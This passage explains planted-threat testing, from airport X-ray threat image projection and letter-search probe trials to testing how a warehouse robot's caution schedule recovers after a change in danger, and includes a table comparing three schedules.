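Airports deal with this by planting false threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A security officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. Officers at the airport in the study found 88 per cent of the planted threats. Under European Union rules, officers who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they go back to screening.

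Planted threat images typically appear in between 1 and 4 per cent of bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers over four years. They needed about 100 images per officer to distinguish good performers from poor ones with reasonable consistency. At the airport studied, where 2.9 per cent of bags had a planted image, an officer would inspect about 3,400 bags before seeing 100 images. Officers who did well on the planted images also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

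Officers who examined 600 of the planted images judged that about a third contained a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Anyone who learns to spot these flaws can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. The US Transportation Security Administration's *Covert Testing* describes a similar problem with undercover tests, which testers replace with harder ones when officers begin to detect them consistently.

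Planting targets can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Mixing in 50 extra displays that contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the original targets, with hardly any false alarms. The benefit seems to come from making targets appear more common. But when the students had to look for both T and O, planting mostly one letter did little to help them find the other.

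So planted hazards have to resemble the real ones and be as varied as the designer can make them. For the warehouse robot, they might include a foam arm that swings into the aisle, a dummy that steps out from behind a shelf and a false sensor reading. The robot should find out afterwards which hazards were planted and leave them out of its estimate of real danger. If hazards were planted on 1 pass in 35 and the robot counted them as real, its estimate would stay near 3 per cent and it would never relax its caution.

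### Measuring how a schedule recovers

A planted hazard shows whether the robot detects danger, but not how it behaves afterwards. To test that, the designer can give the robot a long safe record in a simulation, change the danger at a moment the robot can't predict, and measure how long it takes to slow down and how much harm it does before then. The designer should also run the test with an accident but no change in the underlying danger, to measure how much time the robot loses by responding to a false alarm.

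The next table shows the results of this test for three schedules after 30,000 safe passes. In the first two columns, the probability of harm at normal speed jumps to 1 in 10. In the third, one accident happens by bad luck.

| Schedule | Average passes before the robot slows down | Accidents before it slows down | Slow passes after an accident that was bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | 30 | 3 | 0 |
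| Full reset after any accident | 10 | 1 | 9,998 |
| Suspicion of change, 1 in a million per pass | 10 | 1 | 29 |

If each accident counts as a loss of 10,000 units, the counting rule loses 20,000 units more than the other two rules when the danger changes. The full reset loses almost 10,000 units every time the robot is merely unlucky. The rule based on suspicion of change avoids most of both losses, but it works less well when the change is small. If the new harm probability is 1 in 10, the robot has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no sign of danger on its 29 slow passes and speeding up too soon. That chance rises to about 75 per cent if the new probability is 1 in 100.

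False alarms from a change monitor belong in the same calculation. If each false alarm causes 30 slow passes, it loses 30 units, so the monitor is worthwhile if at least 1 alarm in 333 prevents an accident. The designer can measure both figures by running the monitor on recordings of ordinary days and of staged changes.

The test result can depend on how many safe passes the robot made beforehand. With the counting rule, the robot slows down after one accident if it has made 10,000 safe passes, after three if it has made 30,000, and after ten if it has made 100,000. A designer who tested only the first case would approve a schedule that requires more accidents to restore caution the longer the robot operates safely.
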